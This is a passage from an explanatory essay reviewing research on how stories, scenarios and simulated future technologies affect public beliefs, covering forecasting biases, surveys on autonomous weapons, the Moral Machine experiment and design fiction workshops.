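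This is close to what Yudkowsky said about *The Terminator*, and Carroll's students knew that they had made up the result themselves. Two experiments in *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* found a similar effect in mock jurors, who gave more weight to a defendant's claim that an incriminating DNA match was a coincidence when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match. None of these experiments used a feature film, and an election with two candidates is a much more familiar event than the arrival of a superintelligent machine. People have fewer other examples of an unfamiliar event to draw on, so a vivid one might influence them more, though Carroll's results can't confirm that.

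### When several scenarios help

Writing several stories, a common remedy for the influence of a single one, can make judgement worse. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for about two decades. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes exercises in which experts worked through branching scenarios of a country's future. They raised the probability of so many branches that the totals went above 100%. Flexible thinkers, who were usually his better forecasters, were more prone to this than people who saw the world through one big idea, apparently because they could find something plausible in every branch.

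The court service's planners can easily check for this error, because exactly one of their four worlds must come about and the probabilities must therefore add up to 100%. Suppose they read the stories one at a time and judge their chances as 40%, 35%, 30% and 35%. Those add up to 140%, so at least one estimate is too high. If they scale everything down equally, the figures become 29%, 25%, 21% and 25%. If they think one story was simply better written than the others, they should reduce its probability by more.

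Reading several scenarios can nonetheless correct overconfidence. People asked for a range that they are almost sure contains the right answer usually give one that is too narrow. Paul Schoemaker, who studies decision-making, argued in 1993 that planners could use another bias to offset this one. A coherent story makes an extreme outcome feel more likely than it is, so conflicting stories should widen the range. In his experiments with business students, they did so to some extent. A manager who expects an interpreting system to cost between £8 million and £10 million a year might widen her range to between £4 million and £18 million after reading one story about a price war and another about a monopoly. The wider range is better if she had been overconfident, but would be worse if she already knew the market well.

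Tversky and Kahneman similarly thought that scenarios could usefully stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible, or set bounds on its probability, but could badly mislead people who used them as the main way of estimating it. One reason was the conjunction rule. Another was that scenarios make an outcome reached through one chain of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways. A plan with ten steps, each 95% likely to work, fails about 40% of the time. But each particular failure is improbable, so it is easier to write a convincing story in which the plan succeeds than one in which it fails. A hopeful scenario such as Plan A may therefore make success seem more likely than it is.

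There is some direct evidence that stories about AI broaden people's imagination. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) compares the harms people named when given no story, a story, or a story with interactive discussion. The researchers sorted the answers into 17 types. Without a story, 79% of the answers fell into three types: damage to health, loss of services and invasion of privacy. Cultural harms, political harms and violence that uses technology appeared only in the discussion group.

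The researchers measured the spread with Shannon entropy, which is higher when answers fall more evenly across more types. It was 2.3 without a story, 2.9 with a story and 3.7 with a story and discussion, equivalent to about 5, 8 and 13 equally common types. Most of the increase came with the discussion, so some of it may be due to talking rather than to the story. As with the insights that Dai described, a longer list of possible harms doesn't show how likely each one is.

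### "Killer robots" and science fiction fans

Attitudes are harder to mark right or wrong than probability estimates, but researchers can still ask whether fiction caused them. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, call these weapons "killer robots". Opponents of the ban accuse the campaigners of using pop culture to frighten the public. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and described the work on the website Good Authority.

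Young and Carpenter asked everyone which of a list of hit films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half of the sample answered this question before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so the films were fresh in their minds, and half answered it afterwards. The survey also tested whether the name "killer robots" changed people's views. Neither the reminder nor the name had a significant effect. An earlier survey by Carpenter had also found that support for a ban campaign was the same whichever name it used. (In separate research, Carpenter, in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, interviewed the campaigners themselves.)

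People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger if the film question came first. The link between viewing and opposition is only a correlation, because people chose how much science fiction to watch, and those who watch a lot may differ in age, politics or interest in technology. The effect of question order has better support because the survey varied the order by design. It suggests that reminding fans of these films affects their answers, though only among the most devoted viewers, who were a small part of the sample.

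Young and Carpenter concluded that the public's fears come mainly from the weapons themselves. When people explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. That is good evidence against the claim that a frightening label creates the opposition, but weaker evidence that films have had no influence. Nearly everyone in the United States has some idea of the Terminator, so both halves of the sample had, in a sense, received the treatment before the survey began. Reminding people of the films during the survey can show only what the reminder adds. People also may not know where they got an argument, and could have picked up a sound tactical objection from a film.

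The direction of the correlation also changes with the technology. In February 2024 the survey firm Qualtrics asked 1,015 American adults about two technologies that don't exist: uploading a human mind to a computer, and terraforming (altering a planet so that people can live there). People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of developing mind uploading, even after researchers adjusted for age, education, politics, religion and total viewing. The coefficient was 0.27 on a support scale from 0 to 4. Viewing didn't directly predict support for terraforming, or a belief that either technology was likely. People who felt more immersed in the science fiction they watched were more supportive of terraforming (coefficient 0.20) and thought both technologies somewhat more likely.

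Some of these shows portray mind uploading as horrifying. In one *Black Mirror* episode, a man keeps uploaded minds as prisoners and servants. Frightening stories may still make a technology seem exciting, or people already excited about the future may watch more science fiction and become more absorbed in it. A single survey can't separate these explanations, so it can't show that science fiction persuades anyone.

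### Dystopian films and armed rebellion

The best evidence that fiction changes a political attitude comes from three experiments with random assignment, reported in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018). Participants read a short extract from *The Hunger Games*, in which a cruel elite forces children to fight to the death and a young woman comes to lead a rebellion, and watched scenes from the film. They then rated how far various actions would be justified against a government that people see as unjust, on a slider from "never" to "always". A control group gave its ratings without reading or watching anything first. The first experiment had 272 adults, recruited from an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and the other two had about 700 people of college age.

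These are the average ratings out of 100 for the 550 people in the *Hunger Games* and control groups across all three experiments:

| Action | After *The Hunger Games* | No story |
|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 73 | 74 |
| Property damage | 34 | 28 |
| Cyber-attacks | 34 | 30 |
| Violent protest | 27 | 21 |
| Armed rebellion | 27 | 20 |

The story didn't change people's views of the peaceful option, which they already accepted. It made the violent options seem more justified, though their average ratings stayed low. A seven-point rise on a slider means that people moved a little on average, not that 7% of them became willing to rebel.

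In the first experiment, the researchers also tested *Divergent*, another series about a young rebel in an oppressive society, and got a similar result, so the effect is less likely to depend on one unusual film. In the second experiment, a different group watched violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films, which are about car chases rather than oppression. Their support for violent action didn't rise significantly, so on-screen violence probably doesn't explain the effect.

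In the third experiment, one group read and watched real news about protests in Thailand in 2013 and 2014, including tear gas, water cannons and injuries. Jones and Paris write on Good Authority that the real events had little effect on attitudes, while the fictional ones again made a difference. But the average rating for armed rebellion was 29 after *The Hunger Games*, 23 after the Thai news and 24 in the group that saw nothing. The difference between the *Hunger Games* group and the group that saw nothing wasn't statistically significant, and the difference from the news group was borderline. Jones and Paris also used one-tailed tests, which look for a change only in the predicted direction and so reach significance more easily. The pooled result for armed rebellion would remain significant under a stricter test, but the claim that fiction has more effect than news rests mainly on this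 one experiment with fewer than 300 people.

Their data also show how a correlation can resemble an effect. People who had read or seen *The Hunger Games* before the study rated violent action about eight points higher than people who hadn't, which is close to the seven-point effect of the clips. But people had chosen for themselves whether to read or see it, and the gap shrank to six points when the researchers took age and sex into account. The effect of the clips stayed at seven, as expected if random assignment had worked. The earlier exposure might have had a lasting influence, or people who sympathize with rebels might like stories about them.

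Jones and Paris found no support for the common worry that dark stories make people cynical. Trust in politicians averaged 39 out of 100 with the story and 37 without it, and agreement that democracy needs open debate and opposition was three points higher with the story. They consider it highly unlikely that dystopian fiction could lead people to protest without widespread grievances and an opportunity to act. People gave their ratings in the same session as the clips, so these experiments measure only the first few minutes of an effect.

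The result is evidence against the assumption that people set fiction aside when they form opinions. *The Hunger Games* contains no information about whether armed rebellion against a real government would be right or would succeed, while the Thai news contained at least a little. In a similar experiment, a film about a rogue AI might change people's views on switching off a machine or obeying one. The size of any effect is hard to predict from the dystopian clips, because they concern a subject on which people already have moral feelings.

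### How large the effects are and how long they last

Narrative persuasion is a change in beliefs or attitudes caused by a story. Psychologists have run enough experiments on it for meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies and give more weight to the more precise ones. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 randomized comparisons from 57 articles, with 24,380 participants. The stories were films, television programmes, radio dramas and podcasts, many of them about health or prejudice. The studies include Jones and Paris's experiments.

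On average, people who received a story were 0.24 standard deviations closer to its message than people who received nothing or something unrelated. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the story group would be at about the 59th percentile of the comparison group. The effect was 0.28 on attitudes, 0.32 on beliefs and 0.21 on behaviour. Rahmani and colleagues didn't find convincing effects on how important people considered an issue, or on what they thought other people do or approve of, but only a few studies had measured these.

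The average effect was 0.32 in laboratory experiments and 0.11 in field experiments, where people met the story in conditions closer to ordinary life. The margin of error for the field figure includes zero. Participants in a laboratory have to watch, while people at home can look at their phones or turn the programme off, so the field figure is probably the better guide to a film's effect on the public. It is less than half the overall average. Programmes made to entertain had about the same effect as those made to persuade (0.24 and 0.23).

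Older meta-analyses also find that stories persuade, but their estimates of the effect differ. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, found correlations of 0.17 to 0.23 between receiving a story and agreeing with it or acting on it. A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to roughly 0.35 standard deviations when the groups are equal in size. They got mixed results on whether it matters if the story is fictional, so labelling a story as fiction isn't a reliable way to protect its audience. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, which covers 25 studies and 9,330 people, reports a much smaller correlation of 0.063. Audio and video stories had a significant effect in those studies, but printed ones didn't. This is a reason for caution about written AI scenarios, though a leaflet about cancer screening is very different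 from *AI 2027*.

Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.27 straight after the story and 0.20 in studies that waited more than a day. The difference wasn't significant, and some studies found effects after months or more than a year. But the two averages come from different sets of studies, so comparing them doesn't show how quickly an effect fades. Studies that measured the same intervention at both times are more informative, and the effect declined in almost all of them. Most likely, a story's influence shrinks over time but doesn't always vanish.

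Stories may persuade people more than plain statements of the same content, because a person absorbed in a plot may forget that anyone is trying to persuade her and so may not look for counterarguments. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, tested whether stories have this advantage using 14 studies that compared one story with one non-story message, such as a brochure, both immediately and later. Stories had a stronger effect on attitudes and intentions at both times, and also on behaviour at the later one, but they had no advantage in changing beliefs.

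Rahmani and colleagues also found no statistically significant advantage for stories in 14 direct comparisons. They suggest that the main strength of stories may be the size of the audience they attract. Lifland made the same point about *AI 2027*, saying that people are more likely to finish a story than an argument. If they are right, an AI film changes opinion mostly because it reaches millions of people, most of whom would not sit through a lecture with the same content.

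### Warnings of catastrophe and present harms

Some critics of AI disaster stories worry mainly that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in total. According to DIZH, a digital research initiative in Zurich, the participants came from the United States and the United Kingdom.

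Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. They were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe. The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophic risks but didn't lower concern about present ones. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

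With this many participants, a large distraction effect would have been hard to miss. The result is therefore strong evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI, so that a new worry must displace an old one. However, reading a headline is a much smaller exposure than watching a two-hour film. Expressing concern in the survey also required no sacrifice, whereas someone with one evening to spare for a campaign has to choose between causes.

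*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems like people, cites Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals. But it leaves open whether catastrophic stories affect funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Institutions have to choose between concerns even when their members care about all of them, because a parliamentary committee, for example, can hold only a limited number of hearings. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

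People who campaign on AI have a different complaint, that warnings of extinction don't move the public enough. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings haven't produced sustained action, partly because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and can't see themselves in the story. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. This emphasis on immediate harms matches what Hoes and Gilardi's participants said worried them. But several of Trippenbach and Scala's team work for organizations that want to mobilize the public, and a more persuasive message isn't necessarily a more accurate account of the risk.

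To find out whether disaster stories divert institutions, researchers would have to look at what institutions do. They could count hearings, grants and regulators' staff before and after a widely watched film or a much-discussed scenario, and compare the changes with those in a country where few people saw or read it. That would be harder than a survey, since films don't reach countries at random.

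## Experiments with technologies that do not exist yet

Some researchers invent situations to find out how people would behave if the situations were real, whereas psychologists who show people a clip from *The Hunger Games* study the effect of the clip itself. Some of the invented situations involve machines that nobody has built. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) named this kind of work and set out rules for it in *The science fiction science method*, published in *Nature*. They define science fiction science as using the scientific method to anticipate how a technology that doesn't exist yet will affect what people think and do. Researchers simulate the technology, randomly assign people to different versions of it, and measure how they respond.

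The case for experimenting early rests on the Collingridge dilemma. A government can change a technology most easily while it is new, but that is also when people know least about its effects. By the time the effects are clear, habits and institutions have formed around it. Rahwan and colleagues imagine researchers building a mock version of social media before the real thing and noticing that users kept comparing themselves with people who seemed to be doing better. Futurists already use expert panels and scenarios to look ahead, but they seldom run experiments.

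### Real people in an invented situation

If the court service from the scenario exercise wanted to know how jurors would react to an AI interpreter, its researchers could stage a mock trial. Jurors would wear earpieces, and hidden human interpreters would supply the voice of a system better at rare languages than any on sale. Half of the jurors, chosen at random, would hear the machine alone, while the other half would see a human interpreter sitting beside it, ready to interrupt. The researchers would count how many jurors in each group believed the witness. The experiment would record the reactions of real people, which a novelist describing the same two courtrooms would have to invent.

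Some experiments of this kind measure behaviour instead of opinions. In one series, which Rahwan and colleagues date to about a decade ago, people played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do well if both cooperate but each is tempted to exploit the other. People cooperated less with a benevolent machine than with another human, because they thought it was acceptable to exploit a machine. A survey might have missed this, since few people would volunteer that they would exploit one. Software that bargains on its owner's behalf was still speculative at the time, but it is now on the market.

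*Science Fiction Science*, a statement from Rahwan's research centre at the MPI for Human Development, describes newer experiments suggesting that tax fraud is likely to increase when people can hand tasks to AI agents.

### Why the results may not carry over

Researchers can check an ordinary laboratory finding against how people behave outside the laboratory, but they cannot yet do this for technologies that do not exist. Rahwan and colleagues point out that most findings about behaviour go out of date, while these findings can at best become valid once the technology arrives. They name three things that could prevent this.

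Participants in these experiments may be bad at playing their future selves. People often mispredict their own feelings even about familiar events, and a mock juror knows that nobody will go to prison. The real technology may also turn out differently from the one described. About twenty years ago, researchers asked people how comfortable they would be with nanotechnology that improved their minds, but nanotechnology didn't develop in that direction. Finally, society may change before the technology arrives. The COVID-19 pandemic, for example, made people more willing to accept care robots.

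Rahwan and colleagues recommend leaving less to participants' imagination. When a description is thin, participants fill in the gaps themselves, sometimes with science fiction they know, so answers to a short question about "an autonomous robot" may partly reflect what people remember of the Terminator. Researchers can add pictures, use virtual reality, or build a fake app, as in a study where people received recommendations from an "AI master chocolatier". They can also stage a situation, such as work under a robot boss that blinks and moves its neck automatically while hidden experimenters control its decisions. More expensive options include purpose-built habitats where people live as if they were on Mars.

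A vivid, detailed simulation can mislead because it contains more of the designers' own guesses. Participants may also work out what the designers expect and act accordingly. If the court service builds a superb mock courtroom around the wrong machine, its results will be precise but may not apply to the machine that is eventually built.

Immersion can't help with an unpredictable technology or a changing society, so for those Rahwan and colleagues limit what researchers should study. Their limits concern three things:

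- **Readiness.** The technology should be close. They suggest at least level 4 on the scale of technological readiness that NASA developed, which means that a small-scale prototype exists.
- **Speed.** The effects should appear quickly. An experiment can test whether parents would accept choosing an embryo's traits, but not how much stigma would attach, generations later, to people born with the traits that parents avoided.
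- **Size.** The technology should change life moderately. They give the example of Ada Palmer's novel *Too Like the Lightning*, in which free supersonic flying cars cause nation states to collapse. Participants would have to imagine a whole new world order before they could say anything useful about the cars.

They give mind uploading as an example of a bad topic, which is a reason to give little weight to the survey of science fiction viewers' attitudes to it. For AI, they advise breaking the subject into narrower uses, such as automated medical triage. These limits are sensible, but they exclude most of what people argue about in *AI 2027*, such as how a country would react if machines took over AI research. The method works best on the near future, where scenario writers have also been most accurate.

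### The Moral Machine

In the best-known example, from 2016, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon gave people written descriptions of driverless cars in accidents that would certainly kill somebody. As citizens, people wanted cars to save as many lives as possible, but as customers they preferred a car that put its passengers first.

The team then put the problem on a website, the Moral Machine. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw a car whose brakes had failed. In one example, it can carry straight on and kill three elderly people crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy inside. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred, usually for 13 dilemmas in a row.

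The site varied nine factors. Six described the victims: their number, species (human or pet), age, sex, fitness and social status. The other three were whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. A computer varied these factors at random, so the team could use a technique called conjoint analysis to work out the influence of each one, averaged over all the others. The probability of sparing young characters, for example, was 49 percentage points higher than that of sparing old ones, which means the young survived about three times in four when the choice was between the two.

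The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of high status were weaker. Countries fell into three broad groups, which Awad and colleagues called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much less pronounced in the Eastern group, which includes Japan and Saudi Arabia. People from countries with a weak rule of law were more forgiving of jaywalkers. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States on an established survey of values, the more its visitors' choices tended to differ from American ones (a correlation of 0.49). Random clicking wouldn't produce that pattern, so the answers contain information about the people who gave them. But visitors chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues say the visitors probably resembled internet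 users interested in driverless cars more than whole populations.

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) challenged the Moral Machine experiment because its visitors could not ask for equal treatment. They randomly gave 2,352 Americans and Britons either two options or three. Of those given two options, 87.7% said that a car should save women rather than men. Of those who could also choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9% did so.

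With only two options, people who want cars to favour women may choose to save the women, but so may people who want cars to ignore sex and would save the women only if forced to choose. The 87.7% result therefore does almost nothing to distinguish the two groups (its likelihood ratio is close to 1), whereas adding the third option does distinguish them.

In a reply printed with Bigman and Gray's comment, the Moral Machine team pointed out that only the two unequal options included the word "kill". They suggested rewording the equal option so that the car would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had already tried a less flattering wording, in which the car decides whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by at least 16 points on half of the questions, but 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore sex.

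The team also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who had adjusted sliders to show how much each factor should matter. The middle position, which meant equal treatment, was the most common choice for sex, fitness and social status, although the same visitors had tended to save high-status characters in the dilemmas. For age, most visitors still favoured the young. However, each slider started at a position based on the visitor's own earlier choices, which may have discouraged people from moving it far.

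Together, the two groups' results make it fairly safe to say that people don't want cars to discriminate by sex or status. Whether they want cars to favour children depends on how researchers ask. The team concedes that people may not have one settled preference, only "fragmented, inconsistent preferences" that different methods bring out. The accidents were also unrealistic because there was never any doubt about who everybody was or who would die. Awad and colleagues left out this uncertainty to keep the experiment manageable, but a real car would have to act on an estimate of whether a blurred figure is a child.

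### Which drone should the commander send?

Answers about autonomous weapons can depend even more clearly on the situation described. Most people oppose them when asked without any context. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports that 62% of respondents in 28 countries opposed using them and 21% were in favour. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), a Gallup poll found that 48% of Americans opposed developing AI weapons, but views changed when the question supposed that another country was working on them.

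General questions also mix up views on autonomy with views on weapons, because someone who dislikes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too. A researcher who had run his own experiment on the subject made this point in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016).

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, asked 999 US citizens to choose between two lethal options in an imagined United Nations operation against the armed group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The commander has learned of a suspected training camp in a nearby village and can attack it with either of two drones. A human pilot chooses the target for one, and a computer program chooses it for the other. Each participant read one of five versions of the story and said which drone the commander should use.

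These are the results for the four versions that differed in the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents. Rosendorf and colleagues report the first percentage, and their odds ratios imply the others:

| What participants read about the risk | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| The risk is the same for both drones | about 13% |
| The risk is modestly higher for the piloted drone | about 61% |
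| The risk is much higher for the piloted drone | about 66% |

One extra piece of information turned overwhelming opposition into majority support. A separate survey helps explain why. Its 300 participants, who were given no figures, guessed that the autonomous drone had a 55% risk of misidentifying its target and the piloted one 37%. Many people who reject the autonomous drone therefore do so believing that it is worse at the job. This belief explains only part of the opposition, because people who thought the risks were equal still tended to prefer the pilot, and about a third of participants stuck with the pilot even when the autonomous drone was much safer for civilians.

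In the fifth version, a statement that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths made no significant difference. In another survey, 71% of respondents saw no difference between the two drones with regard to human dignity, although campaigners often argue that killing by machine violates it.

Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Anja Dahlmann ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (2026), people in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk. Earlier experiments had mostly used terrorists as the enemy, which might have inflated support, but in this one it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Overall support was higher in China than in the other three countries.

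Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons cite polls as evidence of the public conscience, which has a place in the laws of war. Rosendorf and colleagues reply that opinion may shift if the weapons prove more accurate than human-operated ones. That is a fair reading of their data, but their participants were told the error rates as fact. In a real dispute, an army would announce the figures, campaigners would challenge them, and the public would have to decide whom to believe. The experiment is good evidence of what people would accept if they were convinced the machine was safer, but not of how many an army could convince.

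### Hypothetical answers and real behaviour

Nobody can yet compare the public's answers about drones with what it would tolerate in a war. But researchers can ask about an invented case that closely resembles a real one and see whether the answers match what people did.

*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compares survey answers with real votes on citizenship. Until 2003, voters in some Swiss towns decided by secret ballot whether individual immigrants could become citizens. Each voter received a leaflet with details such as the applicant's age, sex, origin and education. In 2014 the researchers showed 1,979 citizens of those towns invented applicants with the same kinds of details and asked whom they would accept.

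In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The same prejudice appeared in the survey answers, even though people might be expected to hide it from a researcher. In the best of the five survey designs, people compared two applicants side by side in a table. Its estimates were within 2 percentage points of the real effects on average, despite a gap of more than ten years between the votes and the survey.

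The survey and the referendum matched on how much each characteristic mattered, which is the kind of result the Moral Machine produces. The match is less reassuring about overall levels, such as the 7% who chose the autonomous drone. The Swiss voters also had advantages that people imagining a new technology lack. They knew what citizenship was, had voted on it before, and saw the same information in the survey as in the referendum.

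An experiment in Cambridge had a very different result. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people £20 each and told them that another volunteer was about to receive a series of painful electric shocks. They could spend the money to weaken or stop the shocks, and whatever they kept might be multiplied by up to ten. The other volunteer was actually an accomplice, and the participants watched recordings. A separate group of 26 people only read about this situation and said what they would do.

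People who imagined the choice said they would keep £1.53 on average, while those who faced it kept £12.52. Everyone who faced it kept some of the money, compared with 7% of those who imagined it who said they would. The researchers had also asked 88 other people to predict the difference, and 74% expected people to be kinder when the shocks were real.

The groups were small, and the real task involved 20 decisions while the imagined one was a short written question. Even so, these limitations are unlikely to account for the whole eight-to-one gap. In a second study, FeldmanHall and colleagues gradually added context to the imagined version, and the answers moved closer to real behaviour. This is good support for Rahwan and colleagues' advice to make simulations more immersive.

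A likely reason the Swiss and Cambridge results differ is that Swiss voters paid nothing to accept or reject a stranger, either in the survey or in the booth. In Cambridge, being kind cost participants nothing when they imagined the choice but up to £200 when it was real. If that is the reason, the Moral Machine is a better guide to how people would vote on a rule for driverless cars than to which car they would buy. Other differences between the studies may matter too. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes the evidence that answers to invented dilemmas predict real moral behaviour as "rather mixed".

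### Values before and after a technology arrives

A well-designed experiment can reveal a good deal about what people value today, as long as readers interpret the result in light of the situation described. Most Americans might oppose autonomous weapons and still prefer an autonomous drone that kills fewer civilians. An official who wants to know what the public would object to should therefore ask about both rather than rely on a single percentage. Rahwan and colleagues worry that policymakers will focus on exact figures and overlook the uncertainty around them.

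Researchers will find it much harder to discover what people will value after living with a technology, because the technology can change people's values. Rahwan and colleagues mention the contraceptive pill, which altered norms about sex before marriage. Even a perfect experiment on the pill in 1950 would have recorded the views people held before it changed those norms. But familiarity doesn't always bring acceptance. Companies began selling genetically modified food in the 1990s, and many people still consider it morally wrong. Nobody could have told from the early opinions about the two technologies alone which ones would last.

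The Swiss result held up over ten years partly because attitudes to immigration in those towns had stayed fairly stable, which the researchers could confirm from other surveys. For a new technology, researchers would have to repeat the same experiment as it spreads. They could do this with driverless taxis, which Waymo was already running in San Francisco by 2024. They could put the Moral Machine's questions, with Bigman and Gray's third option, to people there and in similar cities without such taxis, and ask the same people again every few years. If the answers diverged as the taxis became ordinary, the size of the gap would help researchers judge how far to trust people's first answers about the next new technology.

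## What design fiction workshops reveal about public values

In a design fiction workshop, the organizers show a small group something from an imagined future, ask what they think of it and record the conversation. Unlike visitors to the Moral Machine, who could choose only between the answers on the screen, participants answer in their own words. They can raise a concern that nobody had thought to list, or say they would rather not have the technology. The drawback is that every group has a different conversation, and the organizers influence all of them.

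### From film props to workshops

*Hopeful Failure* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2026) credits the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling with coining the term "design fiction" in his 2005 book *Shaping Things*. Sterling defined it as "the deliberate use of diegetic prototypes to suspend disbelief about change", using Kirby's term for technologies that work inside a film. In 2009 the designer Julian Bleecker popularized the idea of making prototypes that suggest a story instead of proving that a device can work. Dunne and Raby had been developing a wider critical practice at the Royal College of Art in London, and they set it out in a 2013 book. They opposed the usual view that designers should serve industry.

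*Speculative Design and the Future of an Ageing Population* (Voss, Revell and Pickard, 2015) describes the film prototypes that Kirby studied as a kind of marketing that can attract investment in things that don't exist yet. Workshop designers use the same technique to invite criticism, but a convincing picture of a working machine may still lead people to assume that it will work and that somebody will build it.

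### Six pictures of 2040

*Speculative design for an ageing population* (2015), a post on the Future of Ageing blog, describes three small public workshops that Voss, Revell and Pickard ran for the British government in February and March 2015. The government wanted to know how an ageing population would affect society. The workshops covered work in Swansea, services in Leicester and transport in Manchester. As far as the designers knew, nobody had used speculative design in UK policymaking before.

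The premise was always daily life in 2040. The designers read about trends in the subject, worked out a consistent imaginary world, and made one to three computer images of it. They put unfamiliar things in familiar places, such as a robot repair shop that reminded one Swansea participant of the local shops selling fridges and washing machines. For Manchester, they drew two versions of the city, one where the state ran transport and one where companies did.

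The organizers told participants that the images were not predictions and that nobody had to agree. The groups then worked through coloured cards. Green was for what people liked, red for what they disliked or found unlikely, and blue for their gut feelings. Yellow was for what they would change in their own lives now if this might be their future, and purple was for what they would want governments or companies to change. The green card was useful because people can easily say what is wrong with a strange picture but find it harder to say what they like about it.

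Voss and colleagues report that people in Leicester were shown a picture that included a smart fridge, which let a company collect data on what its owner ate. They strongly disliked it, but all the groups generally agreed that they would view it more favourably as part of state healthcare. A poll on smart fridges would probably have recorded the dislike but missed that state healthcare would soften it. One younger participant thought the serviced tower blocks in the same picture looked like a prison, while a retired one saw somewhere pleasant to downsize to. In all three cities, people objected that others were designing future systems without consulting them.

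Small details in the images strongly affected participants' reactions. The Leicester scene seemed dystopian at first because the sky was dark and there was little greenery. Participants wondered what the dry weather in Manchester implied about climate change, but the scene was dry only because rain is hard to draw well on a computer. The designers had left people out of every image to avoid stereotypes, and all the groups complained that the scenes seemed empty and unfriendly.

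This weakens one of the main findings, a widespread fear of isolation. People who dread loneliness would find an empty street bleak, but so would most people who don't, so that reaction has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The participants' remarks about pubs, libraries and social groups are better evidence because they drew on the participants' own lives. Voss and colleagues thought they could be reasonably confident in the conclusions because the same themes came up unprompted in different cities. But the same designers had made all the images, and most participants were over 50, so the three workshops are only partly independent evidence.

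### Turning talk into themes

To summarize hours of workshop conversation, researchers usually read the transcript and attach a short label, called a code, to each relevant passage. They then group related codes into themes and check the themes against the transcript.

A participant might say of the fridge, "I don't want a supermarket knowing I eat biscuits at midnight." One researcher might code this as privacy and another as distrust of companies. Only the second code would help explain why people minded less if the health service had the data. Coding is therefore interpretation, and the strength of a theme depends on the passages that support it.

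### A hopeful prompt and broken machines

Basoah and colleagues wanted to know what stories Black Americans would tell if invited to take a hopeful view of AI. Their screening survey drew 172 responses, 71 from people who qualified. Ten people aged 18 to 34 each joined one of two 90-minute online workshops. Jeffrey Basoah, the lead researcher, opened the workshops with an invented adventure story about seven glowing crystals in the Amazon rainforest that reveal a future where AI and people live in harmony.

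Each participant then wrote the introduction, climax or conclusion of a story on a virtual sticky note and moved on to a different part of another story. Whoever wrote the ending could not see the beginning. The researchers adapted the exercise from exquisite corpse, a Surrealist game in which players draw parts of a body without seeing the whole.

The machines in these stories keep failing. A woman loses the smart watch that organizes her day. An AI assistant cooks the wrong meals, mixes up a student's meetings and sends nonsense in text messages, so the student goes back to a paper calendar and asks people nearby for help. Many of the stories end with the characters using less AI or none. Basoah and colleagues call this "hopeful failure" because the breakdowns remind characters of abilities they had stopped using.

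The breakdowns in these stories don't by themselves show that the participants distrusted AI. The researchers had asked for a climax, which usually needs something to go wrong, so someone who trusts AI might well write a breakdown too. One participant remarked that she couldn't think of many films in which technology is entirely positive. What the characters do next is more informative, because the story form doesn't dictate it; the student, for example, could have bought a better assistant.

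The discussion afterwards provided stronger evidence because participants gave reasons drawn from their own lives. In one story, a woman storms off because translating glasses can't handle her tone and accent. A participant connected this with her own experience of people who don't understand her dialect, and another worried that a language might lose speakers if AI systems left it out. However, the researchers had begun by reminding everyone of an earlier session about writing tools and cultural exclusion, so the subject was already on their minds.

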